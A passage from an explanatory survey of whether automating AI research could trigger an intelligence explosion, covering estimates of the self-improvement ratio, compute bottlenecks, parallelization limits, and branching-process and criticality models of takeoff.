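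Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out the gains developers get after training from better prompts, fine-tuning and tools, and they think including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures also leave out, might double it again. Their best guess becomes about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when the supply of computing power grew quickly, so for a fixed stock of chips they reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2.

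The final range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments shift it by more than the gap between 0.8 and 1.4 in the data. At least one adjustment may be too generous. Research on improving models after training began from almost nothing, so its number of researchers has probably grown much faster than the field as a whole. Counting the gains from this research but not the growth in researchers would make r look too high.

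*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson and Eth also helped write, relies on 2025 estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. All three are above 1, which is stronger support than the range of 0.5 to 2. But two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one of them as far as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

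*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates how fast progress would become on these figures. It uses the average values across the three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, AI software would be improving ten times as fast as today.

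The value of λ is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Part of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from something else that grew at the same time, such as the supply of computation.

This matters even if the value of r is right. An r above 1 means that progress will accelerate, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.43, r is still about 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months rather than 17.

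*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also lists reasons why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them, and nobody knows whether the two have the same r. An increase in ability could also be worth more than the model allows, which would make the estimates too low. Even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so a somewhat more capable AI system might add far more to research than extra copies of the existing one.

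*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence for this kind of accelerating growth inconclusive but strong enough to justify preparing for it. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% probability of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching human level at all tasks.

An r below 1 for software wouldn't rule out an explosion by other routes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single sector's feedback would be enough. In their simulation, calibrated to trends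 in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere make growth infinite within six years. The simulation doesn't require a breakthrough in any sector. Because it covers more than software progress on fixed chips, it doesn't provide a new estimate of r comparable to the older ones.

### More researchers than the work can use

All these calculations assume that doubling research labour always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many researchers there already are. Automation would test that assumption far outside past experience. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers, while OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts a human researcher's daily work at about 500,000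 tokens, so those chips could supply a workforce of 20 million, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way.

If research labour rose 1,000-fold and λ stayed at 0.6, progress would become about 63 times as fast before any feedback began. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time would fall only from about six months to one or two, which implies that adding vast numbers of researchers speeds up progress less than λ = 0.6 would suggest.

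Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the staff. The engineers would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they knew what to try next, and significant progress usually takes several rounds. The same is true of AI research. Some computations must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work, learn from each other's results and avoid trying the same thing.

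Trammell therefore adds a third quantity to the model, parallelization technology, which includes anything that lets more researchers work productively at once, such as software for coordinating a team of AI agents. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the conclusions from r still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology it is used to develop, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, an r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out with fixed inputs.

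Nobody has measured this third quantity, and Trammell doesn't claim it will prevent an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know, and that could bring a large one-off gain. But for now the copies also think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show at what group size additional agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

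### Growth in rounds

Ord objects that the differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that every tiny improvement immediately supplies more labour for the next one. Real developers have to finish designing, training and testing a system before it can work on its successor. The fastest-growing loops behave differently when improvement comes in rounds like these.

Suppose each round takes a month and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five months, more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite at every date because each round takes a fixed time. If the same rule operated continuously, A would reach infinity at the end of the first month, which is called a vertical asymptote. Jones's model also has a vertical asymptote when its exponent is above 1.

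An asymptote can return if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that there is one exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, and the total gain from those rounds grows without limit. A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by far exceeding the other.

His example compares two loops. In both, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month. In the faster-growing loop, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. A goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two months. But the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and A is still finite then.

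In the slower-growing loop, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. But all the rounds together take a finite time, about 100.6 months. After 100 months A is only about 500, and within the next three weeks it passes every finite number.

In practice the first loop is obviously the more explosive, so the lack of an asymptote doesn't rule out very fast improvement in AI. The theorem also bears on the argument for a series of breakthroughs, because even the most extreme growth that the mathematics allows doesn't require gains that grow each round. The gains can shrink if their total has no ceiling and the rounds get shorter quickly enough. But a series of step insights wouldn't produce an asymptote if each new system still took months to train.

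Eth and Davidson had already considered whether training time would slow an intelligence explosion, and they thought developers could shorten it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system. A two-month training run then takes about 20 days and still produces a better model. If developers could repeat this indefinitely, the time needed for each round of improvement would approach zero.

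Ord doubts that they can. Some of the loops that improve AI already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that gives it tools and organises its work. But these fast loops improve only a small part of the whole, and he expects their gains to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. AI may shorten each of these loops considerably, but each probably has a minimum length.

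If each round brings the same percentage gain, A at first grows exponentially, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI systems take over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off near some limit. As in Solomonoff's model, the speed-up in the middle phase doesn't require bigger improvements.

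Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements over a limited period. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, that would be faster than exponential growth, but it wouldn't show that an asymptote lay ahead. Similarly, an r above 1 over the range researchers have observed is evidence, but not proof, that growth could become explosive. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their rounds take, since so much of what follows depends on it.

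A takeoff could be dangerous even without this acceleration. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

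## The case that self-improvement fades out

Sceptics doubt that automated research will make progress ten times as fast, or keep it that fast for long. They accept that AI systems will help build better AI systems, but they expect the self-improvement ratio to stay below 1, or to fall below it soon after AI systems take over the research. They think that either the good ideas will run out or AI companies will lack the computing power to test them.

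### Newman's S-curves

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 essay by the software engineer Steve Newman, illustrates weak feedback with a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the savings can't fund an accelerating series of improvements. Teachers also train other teachers, and chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips, but neither feedback loop has led to runaway improvement.

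Newman applies the same pattern to AI as a series of S-curves, in which growth from each approach flattens as developers use up the best improvements. A sceptic can argue from this that a takeoff needs a series of breakthroughs, because the next big idea may restart growth, but the new growth will flatten too.

His examples show that a feedback loop can be weak, but the loop in AI may be stronger. A better chip makes design software run faster, but people still do much of the designing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems could take over a growing share of the research itself. Each advance would then speed up more of the work that leads to the next one.

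We also can't tell from the S-curve argument how high the plateau is. Newman suggests that raising intelligence much beyond the human level might become ever harder, because there are more facts to keep in mind and subtler connections between them. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a limit just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. Species cleverer than humans are presumably possible, since humans are just the first on Earth clever enough to do science. Those first AI systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood, which suggests that much better learning methods exist.

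Several of Newman's premises are now out of date. He thought that AI systems could do little AI research beyond routine coding, and that better coding tools would hardly matter. AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and carry out some research tasks with little supervision. He also thought that self-improvement would have no large impact until developers could do without human training data. They have partly managed that in mathematics and programming, where models now learn from their own successful attempts at problems. Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, do some of the "iterative exploration" that he thought might require a different kind of AI.

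His worry about data still applies in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues note that feedback may have to come from slow and costly real-world experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes a related hypothesis, the "Abstraction Barrier", that AI systems learning mainly from human work may be unable to get beyond human concepts.

Newman also proposed signs to watch for, and the first still supports him. He counts it as evidence against a takeoff if AI keeps improving only because research spending grows exponentially, since spending can't grow like that forever. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips more than triples each year. Nobody has seen progress continue without the extra people and chips,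 though these figures don't show that it would stop without them.

Newman's forecast for human-level AI is fairly modest. He guesses that full automation might multiply the research workforce by 100, and that progress might then run twice as fast for several years, or just keep its existing pace for a while longer. But he thinks hundreds of thousands of AI researchers well above human level would produce some ideas at least as important as deep learning or the Transformer. If so, the AI systems could start new S-curves themselves, and the need for breakthroughs would no longer stop a takeoff. His other obstacles would remain, chiefly the growing difficulty of research and the limited supply of chips, but he finds it conceivable that superhuman researchers would overcome those too.

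### Lambert's three frictions

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, wrote *Lossy self-improvement* for his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. He sets three conditions for runaway self-improvement: a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, a larger improvement from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency as the loop continues. Coding agents had already changed his own work, and he agrees that AI systems are becoming central to AI development. But he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

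The first friction is that AI agents are good at improving one number at a time. An agent can run hundreds of small experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He thinks making many ideas work together, as the best researchers do, is a very different skill from improving one number. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for finding network designs automatically, but AutoML never changed his job.

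Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow automation could produce a "growth spurt" that then stops. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using 50 units of computation, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if they reduce its computation to zero, the total is still 50, so overall efficiency can at most double.

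The spurt continues if AI systems learn to improve the other process as well. Lambert himself expects them to move from writing low-level code to choosing network designs and running minor experiments. A narrow loop could also keep going, because AI systems can speed up AI research without gaining abilities unrelated to it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which algorithms improve faster and faster while more broadly useful abilities do not. If that happened, Lambert would be wrong about the loop but right that much of the improvement doesn't reach users.

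His second friction is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same trouble managing other AI systems, particularly while the agents all produce similar ideas. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about work that can be only partly divided. If a tenth of a job can't be divided, 100 workers finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

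A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the indivisible part may not stay the same size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only humans can do as shrinking when the technology improves, which raises the ceiling on the speed-up. AI systems that think faster could also shorten sequential steps that consist of thinking, but thinking faster can't shorten an experiment that is already running.

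The third friction is that computing power is expensive, and people decide who gets it. Agents can make many small improvements for less than $1 million a day, but Lambert doubts that a company would let them spend billions of dollars on experiments without human control. He doesn't consider this a substantial friction by itself. If agents had already used small budgets well, their company would have a strong commercial reason to give them larger ones. But that would only change who controls the chips, and there might still be too few for all the agents' experiments.

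### Too many researchers for the chips

AI research is largely experimental. Someone has an idea and trains a model to find out whether it works. If a company had a million automated researchers and no additional chips, it would have far more ideas than it could test.

How much this would slow it down depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily research labour and computation for experiments can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of computation to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so careful thinking can make up for missing experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements. When σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, just as each car needs four wheels.

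Economists usually combine the two inputs into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here K is the computation available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if labour increases while computation stays fixed and both have equal weight.

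| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| close to 0 | no increase | no increase |

The effect of extra labour also depends on the weights. If computation has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, a hundredfold rise in labour increases effort only 4.6 times. Duplicated work would further reduce the effect on the speed of progress.

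A takeoff depends on what happens after that first increase. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this formula to the growth model in which progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is above 1, the condition doesn't change. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1, which is harder. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

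Even the middle case could prevent a takeoff on fixed chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that computation has a weight of about two-thirds. If σ is 1, that cuts their central estimates of r to a third, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which puts all of them below 1. Much of the evidence for accelerating progress therefore depends on assuming that automated researchers won't need more chips for their experiments.

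### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. That estimate implies that labour and computation substitute for each other very well.

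The second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of the amount of computation. Leading models have grown, and a test on a model of nearly the same size now takes far more computation, so a company may need much more just to run as many useful tests as before. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the estimate is right, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

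The second result is more consistent than the first. It stays close to zero or below in all the checks, whereas the first ranges from 0.89 to 2.77. The 0.89 estimate comes from a different way of calculating the price of computation, and it puts σ below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

Neither result is reliable, because companies don't publish how much computation they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. If the ratio changed, both results could be wrong, the second badly so. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation went to experiments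 and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu are among those colleagues, and they now call their own findings on σ inconclusive.

### Smaller, better and fewer experiments

The economist's version of the bottleneck argument often uses a value of σ estimated in other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would mean that even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson objects that such estimates often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of two, while automation could change it by many factors of ten. He adds that they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking.

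His most important reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, and the bottleneck disappears whatever the value of σ. But the bottleneck returns if researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of those tests, because its largest training runs use the efficiency gains too.

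So the dispute is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this, but a fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't change their conditions for an explosion, because it makes many more experiments possible only once, and then the shortage returns. To avoid the shortage for good, researchers would have to draw conclusions from ever smaller fractions of a full training run. That may be hardest for the most valuable ideas. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a small test could have made it look unremarkable.

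Davidson also argues from the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at close to full size. If those experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck, but the number of researchers was also rising, and each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements available. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not have new scales to explore.

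Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could look for bugs before a run begins, choose the most informative tests, and stop each run as soon as its result is clear. A researcher who guesses right more often also needs fewer trials. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. The respondents were guessing about a situation none of them has seen, but their answers suggest that better judgement can partly make up for a lack of chips.

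Some research hardly needs large experiments. For example, better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a finished model with little computation. Davidson thinks the usual formula is misleading here because it treats experiments as essential, whereas AI systems would need only one way to improve software without being held back by a shortage of computation. It is an open question how much these methods can improve a model. If they help only until the model's basic abilities become the limit, the shortage of computation will matter again.

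Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and he thinks such a bottleneck would make little difference early on. But under the table's formula, 1,000 times the labour would raise research effort to about 32 times today's level if σ is 1 and only about 10 times if it is 0.83. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will make training 100,000 times as effective within a year. So someone can find the bottleneck objection unconvincing and still think that an explosion of that size will probably not happen.

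### How strong the loop is now

AI systems already help with research, so researchers can look for signs that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that progress will keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The gains that AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared suggest an increase of only about 9% per point, though this figure has been rising.

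This puts the loop below its threshold for now, but the calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year for the whole development process. With that figure, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the present loop would already be above it. The calculation also relies on the engineers' reports, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

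Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect progress to accelerate for a while and eventually die down. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will bring more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they will bring more than ten. Newman also expects a plateau, but at a much lower level.

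## Does a ratio above 1 require large insights?

Those who expect self-improvement to run away and those who expect it to fade agree that the outcome depends on whether the self-improvement ratio stays above 1. The claim that a takeoff needs a series of breakthroughs adds that only step insights can keep the ratio there. Much of this additional claim is a question of logic that can be checked without looking at past AI progress.

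### A sum over sources

The ratio is an average that includes all the later gains a round of improvement makes possible, most of them small and a few perhaps very large. If the small gains alone contribute 1.05, the process would keep growing without step insights, though they make it faster. If the small gains contribute 0.95, something else has to supply the missing 0.05. Step insights are therefore necessary only if small gains fall short of 1 and nothing other than a large idea can make up the difference.

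Things other than large insights might bring the ratio above 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress as a network of feedback loops whose strengths add together. In the first of the two loops in their basic model, better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then find more improvements. The second loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its two links, each measured as the percentage change in the link's output when its input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself when the combined strength of both loops exceeds 1.

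Suppose, for illustration, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. In the other loop, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.6% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes them find improvements 0.7% faster. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.92, so the process fades. If better tools for the agents then raise the 0.7 to 0.9, the total rises to 1.04, which is above the threshold. That change could consist of a hundred small repairs to the way agents run experiments.

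The answer also depends on where one draws the line between a small gain and a step insight. If ideas come in all sizes, someone who counts every twofold saving in computation as a step insight may find that the remaining small gains give a ratio below 1, while someone who counts only tenfold savings may find from the same record that small gains are enough to bring it above 1.

### What the estimates of r include

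Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input over a period. The software growth includes any breakthroughs made in that period, so an r above 1 doesn't show that small gains suffice.

If research input doubles eight times in a decade and software efficiency doubles ten times, r is 1.25. If a single idea supplied three of those ten doublings, r without it would be 7/8, or about 0.88. The estimate from all ten doublings would suggest that progress accelerates, but the estimate from the smaller gains alone would suggest that it fades out. Even a precise estimate of r can't show how much of the real record came from large ideas, which is a separate empirical question.

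Subtracting the breakthrough from the record also doesn't show what would have happened without it. Many small gains refine an earlier large idea and would not have existed without it, so the other seven doublings may also depend partly on the breakthrough. But without that idea, researchers would have spent the effort elsewhere and perhaps found other improvements.

What produces large ideas matters more for a forecast. If they arrive in proportion to research effort, automated researchers will find them faster too, and 1.25 remains the right value for r. But large ideas may depend on things that automation speeds up less, such as new kinds of chips or experience with much bigger models. In that case, automated researchers who put a decade's worth of effort into one year might get the seven doublings that come from small gains but not the three that come from large ideas.

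Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a field has a great idea about once every ten years, a ten-year record may contain none, one or two. In this example, each great idea would change the estimate of r by 0.375, which is enough to move it from one side of 1 to the other.

### Starting and sustaining

Even if small gains push the ratio above 1, they may not keep it there. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes whether progress will accelerate from how fast it could become and where it would level off.

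Suppose that r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of software efficiency. It reaches 1 after two doublings, and then only a new source of gains can raise it above 1 again. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6, the first doubling raises the speed of progress by about 7% and the second by about 4%. Progress is at most about 11% faster than at the start, so few people would call this a takeoff.

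If r starts at 1.2 and falls by only 0.01 with each doubling of software efficiency, it reaches 1 after 20 doublings. Software is then about a million times as efficient as it was at the start and is improving slightly more than twice as fast. A thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings, so it would arrive long before the fall in r mattered. A takeoff therefore needs new sources of gains only if the existing ones run out before it is over, which depends on both where r starts and how quickly it falls.

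*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives a reason to expect the ratio to fall quickly. It compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that nobody had noticed, and leaves the rest. Agents can therefore improve on the best results, but the returns then diminish sharply. The comparison fits a loop that leaves the agent unchanged. In recursive self-improvement, some of the improvements make the agent more capable, as if some of the apples made the robot taller. Progress then continues for as long as each round of improvements makes the agent capable enough to find the next. Otherwise, it requires something else, such as a step insight.

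### A toy model with rare insights

The formulas so far describe averages, as do most formal treatments of runaway growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that capability grows without bound in finite time if an exponent is above 1, much the same condition as in Jones's model. This condition does not distinguish small ideas from large ones, and the paper leaves chance and sudden jumps to future work.

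Chance matters a lot when much of the average comes from rare events. In a toy model with invented numbers, each unit of gain leads to an average of 0.8 further small units. The number of small units follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen when each is unlikely. Each unit also has a 2% chance of leading to an insight worth 15 units. Each unit therefore produces an average of 0.8 + 0.02 × 15, or 1.1, new units.

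Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they use the same kind of model for epidemics and for neutrons in a reactor. Let q be the probability that the line of gains from a single unit eventually dies out. It dies out only if every unit that it sets off also has a line that dies out, so

q = e^(0.8(q − 1)) · (0.98 + 0.02 · q^15)

The first factor covers the small units, and the second covers the 98% chance of no insight and the 2% chance of an insight whose 15 units must all die out. The smallest solution is q ≈ 0.955. A process that starts with 50 units dies out only if all 50 lines do, which has a probability of q^50, or about 10%. For comparison, the table includes a process with the same average of 1.1 but only small gains.

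| | Small gains and rare insights | Small gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Average new units per unit | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dies out from a start of 1 unit | about 95.5% | about 82% |
| Dies out from a start of 50 units | about 10% | under 0.01% |

So two processes with the same ratio can have very different prospects. The one with rare insights usually fails if it starts small, because its small gains fade before they lead to an insight. Starting from a single unit, it has only about an 8% chance of ever producing an insight, and even then it has a roughly even chance of surviving.

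The process can survive because large insights lead to more large insights. At a ratio of 0.8, one unit and all the small units that follow from it add up to 5 on average, so an insight worth 15 units becomes 75. If each of those units has a 2% chance of producing another large insight, one insight leads to 1.5 more on average. If the chance were 1%, one insight would lead to only 0.75 more, the overall average ratio would be 0.95, and the process would always die out eventually. Nobody knows to within a factor of two how often AI research produces large insights, so an argument for takeoff that depends on them is fragile.

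Growth is also irregular at first. After a round of 50 units, the next has about a 36% chance of containing no insight. If it contains none, it shrinks to about 40 units. With one insight it grows to about 55, and with two to about 70. An observer might reasonably conclude during a stall that the process was over.

The irregularity almost disappears at a larger scale. Starting from 5,000 units, the next round contains about 100 insights and usually totals between 5,200 and 5,800 units. A smooth record therefore doesn't rule out a need for large insights, since many arriving at once would average out.

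The averaging assumes that the insights are independent, which probably overstates the chance of a takeoff. If thousands of automated researchers all lack the same idea, adding more may only lead to the same partial solutions, and a large process would then stall as a small one does. But the model also understates the chance by leaving out human researchers, who don't stop when a line of improvements fades and can keep making new starts. With rare insights, it takes about 22 single-unit starts on average to get one that doesn't die out, compared with about 6 when all the gains are small. Dependence on rare insights makes a takeoff less certain and less regular, but it doesn't rule one out.

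### Burtsev's threshold

The toy model keeps its average fixed, but a real research process changes as it advances. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models how the ratio could rise above 1 and later fall below it again. Burtsev treats AI systems, researchers, laboratories and computers as one system, so the self-improvement loop can still include people.

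He measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI systems can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each equal step in x cuts the cost by the same percentage. The speed of progress is the product of three things: a baseline that reflects people, money and chips; the productivity of direct research, which falls as the remaining work gets harder; and a boost from AI systems. The delay before the boost arrives corresponds to the loop's generation time.

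Burtsev builds his threshold number from three quantities:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is the recursive gain, or how strongly an increase in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing impeded it. He calls χ operational closure, which is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. The rate at which direct research becomes less productive as capability rises is σ.

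Suppose an improvement could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain survives the development process. The actual boost is then 1.5%. If the same improvement also makes further progress 2% harder, R is 0.75. Better testing and integration that preserved 80% of the gain would raise R to 1.2 without any new scientific idea.

R is the number of further units of capability that one extra unit produces, much like k in Fermi's pile. When R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, the gain fades. R is also closely related to r. If AI systems do all the research in the growth model from earlier and their improvements take effect immediately, then χ = 1, a = λ and σ = β, so R = λ/β.

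In Burtsev's basic model, more money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing R, because the feedback and the growth in the problem's difficulty speed up equally. Progress can therefore be fast even when R is 1 or less.

Slow progress doesn't prove that the ratio, R, is below 1. At exactly 1, a small extra gain neither grows nor fades, and just above 1 it grows so slowly that the difference is hard to detect. Suppose feedback takes effect after six months, and without it the gain would shrink by about 63% in a year. The gain then takes about 21 years to double if R is 1.05, and about 2.4 years if R is 1.5. A laboratory could pass a ratio of 1 and see nothing unusual on its charts for a long time, especially while its staff and computing power were also growing.

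The delay also limits the speed. With R at 1.5 and a six-month delay, a lead grows by at most half every six months, so it takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers work on it. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the delay or raise R.

### One approach and its successors

Burtsev simulates several futures with different values of a. In the simulations, each approach to AI has a limit, and he arbitrarily places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) 80% of the way. He sets the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts.

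| Recursive gain, a | Behaviour of R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | slightly above 1 for a while, below it before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | above 1 until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | above 1 until after ASI | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these futures contains a breakthrough. In the last, AI goes from AGI to ASI in less than six months within a single approach. This shows that a fast takeoff without step insights is mathematically possible, but not that it is likely. Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says no direct measurement constrains them.

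The second premise, that only step insights lift the ratio, has some support near the limit. As capability approaches the limit, σ grows without bound and R falls towards zero. A breakthrough can move the limit further away, which lowers σ and raises R at once. For example, with a at 6, R is 0.6 when the system reaches the ASI threshold. If a new approach moved the limit out by half, R would jump to about 2.1 and amplification would resume until capability neared the new limit. A series of such breakthroughs would produce separate bursts of amplification.

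In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying growth can't continue forever without new approaches. But a takeoff can be finite, so it needs new approaches only if the present one reaches its limit before AI is far beyond human level.

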